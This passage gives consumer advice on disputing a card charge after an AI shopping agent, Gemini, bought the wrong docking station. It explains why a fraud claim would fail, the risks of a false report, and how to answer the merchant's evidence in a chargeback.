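If the user confirmed an order for a one-monitor dock, no dispute category fits well, because the shop sent what the order described and the user approved it. Some credit cards include return protection, which pays the customer back if a shop won't accept an eligible return within a set period, and it could cover this purchase. The user can also report the mistake to Google. The Google Pay terms don't require Google to pay for the dock, but it may choose to cover the $180 to avoid upsetting a customer when it has just launched a shopping agent.

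If Gemini never asked for confirmation, the user can say so, but the claim may still fail because they told Gemini to buy a dock.

### Why calling it fraud may fail

A fraud claim means that somebody used the card without permission, and nearly everything on record contradicts that when a user has confirmed the wrong dock. The token came from the user's Google Account, Google probably has a record that someone pressed "confirm", and the dock went to the user's home, where it may still be. If the purchase went through AP2, there may also be a signed mandate for that exact model. The user may still be tempted to report fraud because banks have a button for it, fraud claims often move quickly, and the user may sincerely feel cheated.

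The bank will probably ask whether the cardholder, or anyone they allowed to use the card, made the purchase. The truthful answer is yes, which ends the fraud claim. If the user explains that their assistant ordered the item and that they approved it without noticing which model it was, they will have to rely on the shop's return policy, which they could have tried first.

The attempt can also harm the user. A customer who knowingly makes a false report commits fraud. After a fraud report, banks usually cancel the card and issue a new one, so the user may have to update payment details elsewhere. The shop may close the customer's account. If the user later changes the complaint to "wrong item", their earlier statement that they never made the purchase makes them harder to believe, and the return period may have ended by then.

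Users can still report a charge as fraud if someone else has taken over their account, or if they find an order that has no matching request in Gemini. The fraud category is meant for these cases, and it is best to report them the same day.

### Answering the merchant's evidence

Suppose the confirmation listed the two-monitor dock, but the shop sent the other one and refused a refund, so the bank disputed the charge. The bank may credit the $180 to the account during the dispute, but it can take the money back if the shop wins, so the user shouldn't spend it yet.

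The shop usually has a few weeks to answer. It will probably send the order record, the tracking number and its return policy. Tracking proves that a parcel arrived, but not what was in it. A good reply therefore includes a photograph of the model number on the dock next to the model number in the order. The user should also include their message offering to return it, because a shop can often defeat such a complaint by showing that the customer never tried to return the item.

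The conversation with Gemini shows what the user wanted, but it is of limited use in disputing a charge because the shop never saw it and only has to deliver what the order described. If the order was for one monitor, screenshots of the original request won't change the result. They would be much more useful in a complaint to Google.

If the bank sides with the shop, the user can ask for copies of the documents it relied on and check whether they are about the right order. A user who thinks the bank ignored the rules can complain to the CFPB. Even after losing the card dispute, the user can still sue the shop in small claims court without a lawyer, although the filing fee and a morning off work would cost a good part of the $180.
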